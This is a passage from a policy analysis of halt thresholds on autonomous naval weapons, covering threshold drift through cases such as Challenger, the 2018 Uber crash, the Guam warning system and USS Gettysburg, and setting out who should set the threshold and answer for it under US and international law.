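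The ten-second limit comes instead from research on identifying friendly forces in combat, in which people did worse when position reports were about ten seconds out of date. This is a reason to keep an operator's data fresh, but it is little help in deciding how long the operator should spend looking at it. The evidence therefore supports a minimum of several seconds, but not five in particular.

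On the figures used earlier, a five-second minimum review would not lose the ship any shots at an incoming missile, but a ten-second minimum would lose it one of its four shots at a 300-metre-per-second missile detected at 25 kilometres. If repeated jamming caused six halts a minute, even five-second reviews would take up half of the operator's time.

The exemption for incoming munitions is harder to apply to a halt, because the operator may be trying to work out whether the object is a munition. The exemption could lapse when the trigger halts the weapon, unless the object is moving too fast to be an aircraft and a second sensor confirms its speed.

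An operator can wait out a minimum time without checking anything. Americans for Responsible Innovation agrees that operators also need training, good displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine. Its longer paper describes a Patriot accident in Iraq in 2003 that happened despite a deliberate human step. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, the US Army kept launchers on standby so that they could not fire until someone brought them to ready status. A tactical director later ordered launchers to ready status only as a preparation, and the system fired automatically, destroying a US Navy jet and killing the pilot. Ending a halt should therefore require a separate command that authorises one engagement and does nothing else.

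The software could also ask the operator to enter what the camera shows before re-authorising. This takes a few seconds, and an operator in a hurry might enter "missile" every time. A navy could measure how often that happens with a method from airport security, where software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage. On quiet patrols, the ship's software could insert simulated anomalies and record how many the operator approved. These would give the navy a measured compliance rate to use when setting the threshold, and would make genuine-looking halts more common. The software would have to stop inserting them before a real attack, and operators would need to know that it had, or they might mistake a real anomaly for a drill.

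## How do thresholds drift under operational pressure?

Operators who get too many false halts may ask for a less sensitive trigger. If their unit agrees to one small change after another, the threshold can drift far from the setting that engineers tested, even though nobody decided to move it that far. A change ordered for a raid is not drift, because a captain makes it at a known time and can reverse it.

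Operational pressure mostly pushes the threshold up, because operators see every false halt but rarely learn of a missed anomaly. At a threshold of 1.0 and a base rate of 1%, the ship in the earlier example has about 16 false halts in every 100 engagements, but only one missed anomaly in about 630. Even that one may go unnoticed. In the earlier case of a jammed radar, 90% of the objects were real missiles, so a ship that missed the anomaly and fired would usually destroy a missile, and nobody would have a reason to investigate.

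### Adjusting the threshold after every error

Suppose the ship's unit raises the threshold by one small step after each false halt and lowers it by one step after each missed anomaly. This may seem even-handed, but the threshold settles only where the two errors are equally frequent:

(1 − p) × false-halt rate = p × miss rate,

where p is the base rate. With p at 1% and d′ at 2, that happens at a threshold of about 2.47. In 10,000 engagements the ship would then have about 67 false halts and 68 missed anomalies. Since only 100 of those engagements are anomalous, the trigger would be missing 68% of anomalies.

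The unit has treated one miss and one false halt as equally good reasons to move the threshold. A threshold of 2.47 is best only if a miss is about five times as bad as a false halt. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the expected harm is more than twice as high at 2.47 as at 1.0.

The threshold rises further if some misses never come to light, because nothing then prompts the unit to lower it.

| Share of misses that come to light | Where the threshold settles | Anomalies missed | Cost ratio that would justify it |
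|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.47 | 68% | 5.2 |
| Half | 2.67 | 75% | 3.5 |
| One in ten | 3.13 | 87% | 1.4 |
| None | it keeps rising | nearly all, eventually | none |

The third row may be the most realistic. If nine in ten of the objects are real missiles, and the unit learns of a miss only when the ship has fired at an airliner, the unit discovers about one miss in ten.

The miss rate would rise fastest at the start. With steps of 0.05, the threshold would rise from 1.0 to 1.5 in roughly 100 engagements, almost doubling the miss rate from 16% to 31%. The unit would see about ten false halts in that time and probably no misses, so every change would look justified. The threshold would reach 2.0, where the trigger misses half of all anomalies, after about 400 engagements. After that it would rise more slowly, because false halts would be rare.

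To keep the threshold near 1.0 with this method, the unit would have to lower it by 99 steps after every miss. At 0.05 a step, the correction for a single miss would make the trigger halt nearly every engagement. A unit should therefore adjust the threshold using counts of false halts and misses over a long period, rather than after each event.

No real unit would follow such a mechanical rule. If a missed anomaly killed 150 airline passengers, the navy would probably lower the threshold a long way at once, then start raising it again in response to false halts. A real record might show slow rises with occasional sharp falls.

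A weapon can also start halting less often while the threshold set in its software stays the same. A crew might raise the effective threshold by excluding an area where false halts are common, turning off a comparison between two sensors, or making the software wait before acting on a high score.

### Three accounts of drift

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage them. From the second shuttle flight onwards, engineers sometimes found damaged O-rings. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how they analysed the damage, judged it acceptable, recorded their reasons and then came to expect that amount of damage. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers mostly followed NASA's procedures,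 and each safe flight seemed to confirm their latest judgement.

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), former US Army officer Scott Snook argues that units gradually replace written procedures with local habits that suit their daily work, which he calls practical drift. The habits may do no harm until two units have to depend on each other, when each may assume that the other is following the written plan. Snook studied a case from 14 April 1994, when two American F-15s shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were transmitting an identification code meant for flights outside the no-fly zone, while the fighters were checking for the code used inside it.

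Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, put more weight on ordinary pressures at work. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he describes people adjusting how they work within limits set by cost, workload and safety. Managers want to reduce costs and workers want to reduce effort, so both tend to push practice towards the limit of safe operation. When a system has several layers of protection, weakening one usually has no visible effect, so people may not know how close they are to the limit until an accident happens.

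Drift would show up in a different place under each account. If the ship's threshold drifted as Vaughan describes, its log would contain a signed justification for every step, each comparing the new setting with the previous one. If it drifted as Snook describes, the log might still show 1.0, but the crew would have stopped using the infrared camera in bad weather while engineers ashore assumed the check still included it. If it drifted as Rasmussen describes, the threshold would rise when the crew was busiest. Locking it might only lead the crew to save time elsewhere, for example by re-authorising engagements after a quick glance.

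All three accounts draw heavily on studies of past accidents. Many organisations depart from procedure without having an accident, and some of those departures are improvements. The accounts are therefore better at explaining how drift can lead to disaster than at predicting how often it will.

### Uber's one-second delay

On 18 March 2018 a test car running Uber's self-driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then labelled her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different moments. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

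The software then held back emergency braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression" and told investigators it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve hard when there was no danger. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and find another path, and the human operator time to take over. But the software did not alert the operator when the delay began, and she was looking down while her phone streamed a television show. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, which happened at 39 mph.

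The delay worked like a higher threshold, because the car would not act on evidence of an emergency unless the evidence lasted a full second. A halt trigger that ignored brief anomalies would likewise have fewer false halts, but it would also be slower to stop a wrong attack.

Removing the delay probably wouldn't have prevented the crash, and the software's earlier failure to predict the woman's path mattered more. By the time the software recognised the emergency, the car would have had to brake harder than Uber's design allowed to stop before reaching her. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that braking within the design limits from that moment would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35. Even that would have required a different design, because Uber's software did not use maximum braking just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

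Uber chose the delay deliberately, so it is not an example of drift on its own, but the combination of decisions around it is closer. The car's built-in Volvo system for avoiding pedestrians was inactive during Uber's tests. Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked recordings of their behavior. Together, these choices left one person responsible for preventing a crash, with little to ensure that she was watching. The NTSB concluded that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed to the crash.

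Streetsblog USA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) describes something closer to a change of threshold. It reports that two anonymous sources at Uber told The Information that the company had "tuned" its emergency braking to be less sensitive to unidentified objects. This second-hand claim is much weaker evidence than the NTSB's account of the delay. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the rest of Uber's fleet of that model ran on the same system, so any weakness in the braking design was probably present in every car.

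### The altitude warning at Guam

An altitude warning system at Guam shows how a temporary change can become permanent. The system alerted air traffic controllers when an aircraft flew too low, or was about to, so that they could warn the pilots, but it also produced many nuisance alerts. According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), staff prepared new settings in March 1993 that limited the warnings to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. The ring covered less than 4% of the area within 55 nautical miles, and none of the airspace near the airport.

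Officials at Guam, at a regional office and at a technical centre had reportedly agreed to use these settings only until they found a better solution, but no document records the agreement. The settings took effect in February 1995. An evaluation that July reported that the warnings were inhibited, but the settings stayed in place. In February 1996 technicians prepared a new software version with the same restriction, and it took effect two months later.

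On 6 August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill about three miles from the runway, killing 228 of the 254 people aboard. The controller's low-altitude warning system produced no alert. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) gives the probable cause as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and his crew's failure to monitor him. It lists the Federal Aviation Administration's decision to inhibit the warning and its poor management of the system as contributing factors. A working system would have given the controller a chance to intervene, though the controller might not have warned the crew in time.

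The original decision was deliberate, and the pressure behind it fits Rasmussen's account. The drift came afterwards, when the restriction, which was meant to be temporary, stayed in place and carried over into a new version of the software. People who didn't know about it could reasonably have assumed that the warnings still worked, as in Snook's account.

The FAA restored the system to full operation on 23 August, 17 days after the crash, and adjusted other settings to reduce excessive alarms. So there was an alternative to switching off nearly all the warnings, though perhaps not an easy one, since the facility was still getting an average of 18 nuisance alarms a day in October.

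### Demand for targets in Gaza

Pressure may also change the standard for choosing targets. An April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, reposted by Progressive Hub as *Israel Is Using AI to Direct Its Bombing Terror Campaign*, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. It described Lavender, an AI program that the army allegedly used to rate how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. According to the investigation, the number of people marked as targets depended on the army's rating threshold, and officers under pressure to produce more targets accepted lower ratings when too few people met it.

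The Israeli army disputes this, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* reports that the army calls the system only a tool for managing intelligence. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the army rejects "outright" the claim that its AI tools were part of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people. If the army's description is accurate, Lavender had no threshold of this kind to change. The officers had first-hand experience, but they spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot check their account against the system's logs.

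Other reporting describes changes that senior officials may have ordered. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* cites sources who say that officials significantly lowered the criteria for killing people in their homes and allowed more civilian deaths in each strike. In a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, the researcher Steven Feldstein says that the army appeared to have relaxed its limit on civilian casualties. Such orders would be policy decisions, further from drift than accepting lower ratings on days with too few targets.

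Lavender is used to select targets, not to halt attacks, so lowering its threshold leads to more attacks. But if the officers' account is right, the pressure was similar. Commanders notice a shortage of targets at once but may never learn that someone they killed was not a militant.

### Known faults on the USS Gettysburg

The cruiser Gettysburg had trouble with its identification system for weeks before it shot down an American jet in December 2024. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation, in which several crew members described frequent and varied faults, including out-of-date identification data. Seck reports that the strike group (the carrier and its accompanying ships) left these faults essentially unaddressed.

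So some people knew about the continuing faults, but the evidence doesn't show that those on duty during the shootdown had knowingly accepted them. According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch in the ship's combat centre had changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators didn't know that the identification system was malfunctioning. Investigators also found a false belief that the identification system and data link were working. The case therefore fits Snook's account better than Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, which would require people to have examined the faults and judged them acceptable. The published accounts describe no such judgement.

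The crew may have been unable to fix the problem. A Navy officer told reporters that the identification fault affected ships across the fleet and required new software. The Navy says it has spent over $55 million since the incident correcting weaknesses in the Aegis system. Even so, the crew could have reported the faults properly and told each new watch about them. Investigators held the captain responsible partly because he could have understood and mitigated the ship's problems. They also found that people at several levels could have prevented the engagement.

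Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group. His admission suggests that people dealt with problems separately without adding up the risks. Readers could miss this if they read only the Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), which mentions poor integrated training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion, but not the faulty identification system.

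No source reports that the Gettysburg had a halt trigger. If it had, and the anomaly score had included the health of the identification system, the trigger might have halted engagements repeatedly for weeks. Those halts would have been correct, because the crew could not rely on the system to recognise friendly aircraft. But the crew would still have faced pressure to raise the threshold or remove identification from the score. Persistent faults can therefore cause drift even if few halts are false.

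### Telling drift from justified recalibration

A higher threshold can reflect new evidence rather than drift. Suppose a navy reviews a large sample of engagements and finds anomalies in only 0.1% of them, instead of the 1% it had assumed. At a cost ratio of 100, it should raise the threshold from 1.0 to 2.15. Another unit might reach 2.15 through months of complaints about false halts, but only the navy has estimated how many anomalies the new setting will miss and decided that the number is acceptable.

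Drift can reduce harm if the tested setting was wrong. If a missed anomaly is only ten times as bad as a false halt, moving the threshold from 1.0 to 2.47 would reduce expected harm over 10,000 engagements from about 1,740 units to about 750. The improvement would be luck, because the unit would have made the same changes if misses had been 100 times as bad.

A justified change can also become unjustified later. Suppose salt on the ship's infrared camera adds 1 to every anomaly score. At a threshold of 1.0, the ship would halt in half of all sound engagements. Raising the threshold to 2.0 would return both error rates to their original 16%. But if someone then cleaned the lens and left the threshold at 2.0, the trigger would miss half of all anomalies. The change at Guam was much cruder, but it was also left in place too long.

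False halts alone do not justify a higher threshold. Before raising it, the unit should review the halts and a sample of the engagements that continued, and estimate the miss rate at the new setting. It should also compare that setting with the last one engineers tested, since a series of small changes can look harmless when the unit compares each setting only with the previous one.

### Detecting and reversing drift

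Keeping a log of changes takes little effort and would have helped at Guam, where nobody could find a record of the original agreement. The ship's log should include excluded areas, disabled sensors and added delays as well as changes to the threshold. It should also show how far the threshold has moved in total from the tested setting. As calculated earlier, a threshold within about 0.3 of the best one does less than 10% extra harm. The navy could let a unit adjust the threshold on its own until it is 0.3 from the tested setting, then require an outside review. In the example with steps of 0.05, the review would come after a net rise of six steps. A log would not show informal habits, such as re-authorising engagements after a glance, unless it also recorded what operators did during each halt.

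Control charts can reveal some changes that nobody has logged. Walter Shewhart of Bell Laboratories developed them in the 1920s to monitor manufacturing. A chart plots a measurement over time, with limits usually set three standard deviations above and below its expected value. At a threshold of 1.0, the ship should have about 17 halts in every 100 engagements, including correct ones. If each point on the chart covered 100 engagements, the limits would be about 5 and 28. A drift to 1.5 would lower the average to about seven halts, which is still within the limits. If each point covered 400 engagements, the expected number would be 66 and the lower limit 44. The chart would then reveal the drift, because a threshold of 1.5 would produce only about 29 halts.

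A unit using such a chart would need to investigate an unusually low number of halts, though a busy crew might welcome it. The limits should come from the original tests, because limits recalculated from recent data would move with the drift and might never reveal it. Even then, the chart can't show whether halts fell because the threshold rose or, for example, because the weather improved.

Simulated anomalies, like those suggested earlier for checking operators, can also test the trigger itself. They provide better evidence than a chart because the testers know the right answer. The trigger should miss about five of 30 test anomalies at a threshold of 1.0 and about 15 at 2.0. If the navy investigated whenever the trigger missed ten or more, it would investigate after about 1.5% of tests if the threshold were still 1.0 and about 98% if it had drifted to 2.0. At 1.5, it would investigate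 after a little under half of tests, so it would need larger or repeated tests to catch drift early. Waiting for 30 real anomalies instead would take about 3,000 engagements, and many of the anomalies would go unnoticed.

The FAA's response to the Guam crash supports this kind of testing. It recertified the warning system at all 193 sites and found a problem at one, where staff had not adapted the settings to a new radar. It also flew aircraft to test the system at 23 sites and discovered an area in South Carolina where the warnings were inhibited. The requirements for inspecting new radars had not included the warning system. Live tests can therefore find faults that routine inspections overlook, though tests of a weapon will only cover the kinds of anomalies that engineers have thought of.

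These measures help only if someone has to act on the results. The 1995 evaluation at Guam found that the warnings were inhibited, two years before the crash. When a test on the ship fails, a named person should be responsible for fixing the problem by a deadline, and the navy should consider restricting the weapon if the deadline is missed.

Returning the threshold to its tested setting on a schedule would limit drift even if nobody noticed it. If the unit kept raising the threshold in steps of 0.05 but returned it to 1.0 after every 100 engagements, the trigger would miss about 23% of anomalies on average, instead of eventually missing 68%. Software updates are a natural time to reset it. The new version should start with the tested setting, whereas the new software at Guam kept the old restriction. The unit should then have to justify any exception again.

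Returning to the tested setting leaves the cause of the drift in place. If a threshold of 1.0 causes more halts than the crew can review, the crew will soon want to raise it again or find an informal way around it. Engineers would need to reduce false halts by improving the sensors or adding a second automatic check. Until then, the navy might need to put more operators on the ship.

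## Who should set the threshold and answer for it?

At least six groups influence the halt threshold on the ship in the earlier example. The groups that act first know the least about the attack the ship will face. The operator knows the most about the object on the screen but has only seconds to act.

| Who | When they act | What they know | What they control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Years before use | How scores behaved in development | How the software calculates the score, the default threshold and the range of settings |
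| Tester and legal reviewer | Before fielding | Error rates on staged anomalies, and what the law requires | Whether the evidence is good enough, and what limits to recommend |
| Approving official | Before development and before fielding | Summaries of the tests, and why the military wants the weapon | Whether the weapon enters service, and on what conditions |
| Commander | Days to minutes before an engagement | The threat, nearby air traffic and recent halts | Where and when to use the weapon, and any setting left open |
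| Operator | During the engagement | The camera image and the track | Whether a halted weapon resumes |
| State | Throughout, and after an accident | What its officials report | Laws, budgets, investigations and compensation |

### Why a default threshold is a value judgement

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make moral judgements even when they are only assessing evidence. His argument runs as follows:

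1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Rudner compared the claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. We demand stronger evidence for the first because a mistake could kill someone. Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk.

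Whenever the ship's weapon continues an engagement, it acts on the hypothesis that its picture of the situation is sound. At a base rate of 1%, an engineer who sets the default threshold at 1.0 treats a missed anomaly as about 100 times as bad as a false halt, and one who sets it at 2.15 treats a missed anomaly as ten times as bad. The engineer may never have thought about either ratio, and may have chosen 2.15 because the weapon kept halting during a demonstration.

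Engineers often follow a convention, such as allowing 5% false alarms, without weighing any harms, and one could object to the fourth step on that ground. But a convention still implies a judgment about how bad false halts are relative to missed anomalies, just as a cap on errors does. Rudner's argument shows that technical evidence alone can't justify a default, even if some engineers don't consciously make a moral choice when they set one.

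### Can engineers supply the curve and leave the choice to others?

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. He imagined a doctor deciding whether to give a child a polio vaccine and a vet deciding whether to give it to a monkey. They need different levels of assurance that the vaccine is safe, so no single verdict from a scientist could serve both. Similarly, engineers could give the navy an ROC curve and let it choose the threshold.

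This is good advice, since the same threshold rarely suits both a patrol and a raid. But Rudner had anticipated the reply, pointing out that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas showed that such judgements also affect the data. One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Between 1978 and 1990, three sets of pathologists examined the same liver slides and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting borderline cases as tumours risks exaggerating the danger of dioxin, and leaving them out risks understating it.

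An ROC curve for a halt trigger depends on similar decisions. Suppose reviewers label 10,000 recorded engagements. In 100 of them the picture was clearly wrong, and in another 50 the sensors disagreed slightly and experts can't agree whether it mattered. If the clear anomalies score 2 on average and the borderline cases score 1, a threshold of 1.0 misses 16% of anomalies when reviewers count the borderline cases as sound, but 27% when they count them as anomalous. Engineers can partly address this by supplying both curves.

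Jeffrey's advice helps least when users rarely change the default. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The classification criteria covered missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. These criteria were for identifying targets rather than triggering halts, but the case shows how a general-purpose setting can stay in use in a war it doesn't suit.

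Suppose a supplier gives a navy the full ROC curve and a default threshold of 2.15, and the navy believes a missed anomaly is 100 times as bad as a false halt. On the earlier figures, a ship that keeps the default does about 5,700 units of harm in 10,000 engagements, compared with 3,200 at a threshold of 1.0. If only one ship in ten lowers the threshold to 1.0, the fleet avoids a tenth of the harm it could have avoided.

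One remedy would be to show beside each threshold setting the implied ratio of harm between a missed anomaly and a false halt, and to require a named official to sign for the setting chosen. At 2.15, the official would be signing a statement that one missed anomaly is as bad as ten false halts. This would be better than having the supplier leave the default blank so that the weapon won't run until someone enters a threshold, because a busy official would probably just ask the engineers what to enter.

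### Fixed, delegated or left to the operator

If officials fix the threshold before fielding, testers and lawyers can examine the exact setting the weapon will use, and it is clear who chose it. This approach suits a munition with no data link better than a ship whose conditions change.

The second option is to let commanders choose within limits. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes mission command, a leadership style that NATO has adopted. Leaders state their intent and how much risk they will accept, then trust subordinates to make local decisions. For a halt trigger, senior officials would approve the presets described earlier, and the captain would choose among them.

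In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) warns against keeping launch authority for autonomous weapons at unnecessarily high levels. The same concern applies to the halt threshold. If only fleet headquarters could approve a less sensitive preset, a raid might be over before the answer came.

The third option leaves the threshold to the operator, who has the latest information but must also review the halts. In 100 engagements at a threshold of 1.0, the operator reviews about 17 halts, which takes nearly six minutes at 20 seconds each. Raising the threshold to 2.15 cuts this to about two halts and saves five minutes, but the trigger then misses far more anomalies. A tired operator could make that change without intending harm. This option would also let the operator decide how often the weapon halts for a human check.

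It therefore seems best to let the ship's captain set the threshold within limits, provided that the captain doesn't also decide how to weigh some people's lives against others'. The captain is well placed to estimate how common anomalies are and how likely an attack is. But how much risk sailors should accept to protect airline passengers is a moral question, and the captain's own crew are among the people at risk. A senior official who answers to the public should settle that question in advance, along with the legal cap on missed anomalies.

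Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues argue in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the tolerable level of risk should depend partly on how much risk a community is willing to accept, and that a forum representing many interests should decide this. They admit it is hard to say who belongs to the relevant community when the weapons cross borders. For example, a naval weapon could endanger an airliner carrying passengers from 20 countries, and the navy's own government represents only some of them.

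A captain could still get around the official's decision by changing the estimates. With the same moral weights, claiming a base rate of 0.1% instead of 1% raises the best threshold from 1.0 to 2.15. The ship should therefore record each estimate, and reviewers ashore should compare it with the anomalies they later find.

### Does the last person take the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a human operator shares control with an automated system, the operator can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

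One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, suddenly flying by hand with unreliable readings, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died. A halt puts an operator in a similar position, because it hands over the decision when the sensors are least reliable.

The aftermath of the 2018 Uber crash also fits her account. An Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The operator was partly to blame, but the company's decisions had left the car dependent on her attention.

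Records could also shift blame towards the ship's operator. In 10,000 engagements at a threshold of 1.0, the trigger catches 84 anomalies and misses 16. If the operator mistakenly lets two of the 84 proceed, the log will show both mistakes with the operator's name and the exact time. It will show no human decision for the 16 missed anomalies, although they are eight times as numerous and result from a threshold that someone chose.

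People other than the last person to act can also be to blame, as the captain and the fleet commander were in the Gettysburg case. But excusing every operator would be a mistake, because an operator who approves a halted engagement without looking at a working camera has failed at the one task the halt exists for.

Responsibility should depend on what each person knew and could have changed. Investigators could start by asking who chose the threshold, what miss rate they accepted and how many halts the operator had to review that hour. Deveraux proposes standard procedures for reporting and investigating unintended engagements, perhaps with a database like the one the American military keeps for aviation accidents. He also argues that people always control autonomous weapons, since people design them, give them missions and decide where to use them. That is true, but when many people share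 control, each can blame someone else unless a particular person has signed for the threshold.

### Command and state responsibility

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally liable for crimes committed by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The United States has not joined the court.

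This rule rarely covers a badly set threshold, because it applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. A weapon can't commit one, and an operator who honestly mistakes an airliner for a missile usually hasn't either, since the statute makes attacking civilians a war crime only if the attack is intentional. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 personnel but prosecuted no one, on the grounds that the crew had not known they were attacking a hospital.

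A commander could still be guilty because of his own decision. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted this to include recklessness. If an officer reads that a munition misses 56% of anomalies at a certain setting, then sends it over a crowded town at that setting merely to avoid interruptions, a prosecutor could argue that he was reckless. That would be much harder to argue against an officer who had never seen the figure, which gives armies a perverse incentive to withhold miss rates. Approving officials should have to send those figures to every commander who uses the weapon.

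States are responsible for what their armed forces do, so victims don't need to prove whether the engineer, the captain or the operator was at fault. Under Article 91 of the protocol, a state that breaks the protocol's rules must pay compensation where appropriate. But lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the law when its forces make an honest and reasonable mistake.

Compensation can also take years. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the airliner that USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed, without admitting legal liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims. A payment by the government eight years later gives an engineer or a captain little reason to choose a threshold more carefully.

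### Who approves an American weapon?

Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the Under Secretary for research before development and the Under Secretary for acquisition before fielding. In 2023, when the Pentagon created a working group to support these reviewers, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz stressed that the reviewers were still "ultimately making the call", according to Breaking Defense.

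The Deputy Secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. Congress must be told within 30 days of any waiver why it was granted and how long it should last, according to AGORA's summary of the law, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

A halt threshold could still escape senior attention. The ship's defence system would probably be exempt from the review, and Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that it was unclear who decides whether a weapon needs to be reviewed. The directive also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this means people decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but it does not require manual control, so a commander could meet that standard while knowing nothing about the threshold.

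If a weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, testers must evaluate it again to confirm that it has kept its safety features (Congressional Research Service, 2024). If a new threshold counts as such a change, a captain could use only settings that testers had already evaluated.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered a rewrite of the directive, requires that no company be able to disable or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier therefore could not quietly change a default threshold in a software update. The memorandum also calls for systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. But its section on accountability covers free speech, surveillance and privacy, and does not settle who answers for a mistaken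 attack.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a rapid revision. Gallego (2026) was concerned that the revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. In early December it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had issued the new version.

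Under the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine, commanders answer for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV published. The doctrine suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. A commander could therefore have to answer for the effects of a halt threshold that an engineer chose and no guideline covers. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

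Other new policies favour speed. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth told officials in a memo of 5 November to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, his earlier instructions ruled out repeat safety reviews of the same system for the same use unless a material change created a new risk. Those instructions did not change the rules for operating the weapons. Delays can lead to deaths, so recording them is reasonable. But if officials must explain every refusal and keep no similar record of the risks they accept when they approve a weapon, they have a reason to approve doubtful settings.

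The Pentagon plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate proposal for a similar command with authority over operational testing. Under that proposal, an organisation under pressure to field weapons quickly would help judge whether their halt triggers were good enough, so independent testers would be a safer choice.

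A draft defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June would strengthen accountability in other ways. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that it would require ways for people to intervene or end an attack, records of how a weapon selected its targets, and a central database of failures and near misses. The House version was less specific, and the Senate's provisions faced an uncertain path through Congress. If the database included false halts and missed anomalies, officials could use it to estimate the error rates used in the threshold formula.

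### Is a halt threshold a "mission parameter"?

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on mines, blinding lasers and other weapons. A group of government experts drafted possible rules. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, the group agreed on the elements of an instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

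On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". Most countries supported binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible, but Anews reports that the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one.

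Under GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft from December, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its "mission parameters", including through machine learning during use, without human intervention. The draft does not define mission parameters. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from September, describes a later version in which only a human can change the target and mission parameters.

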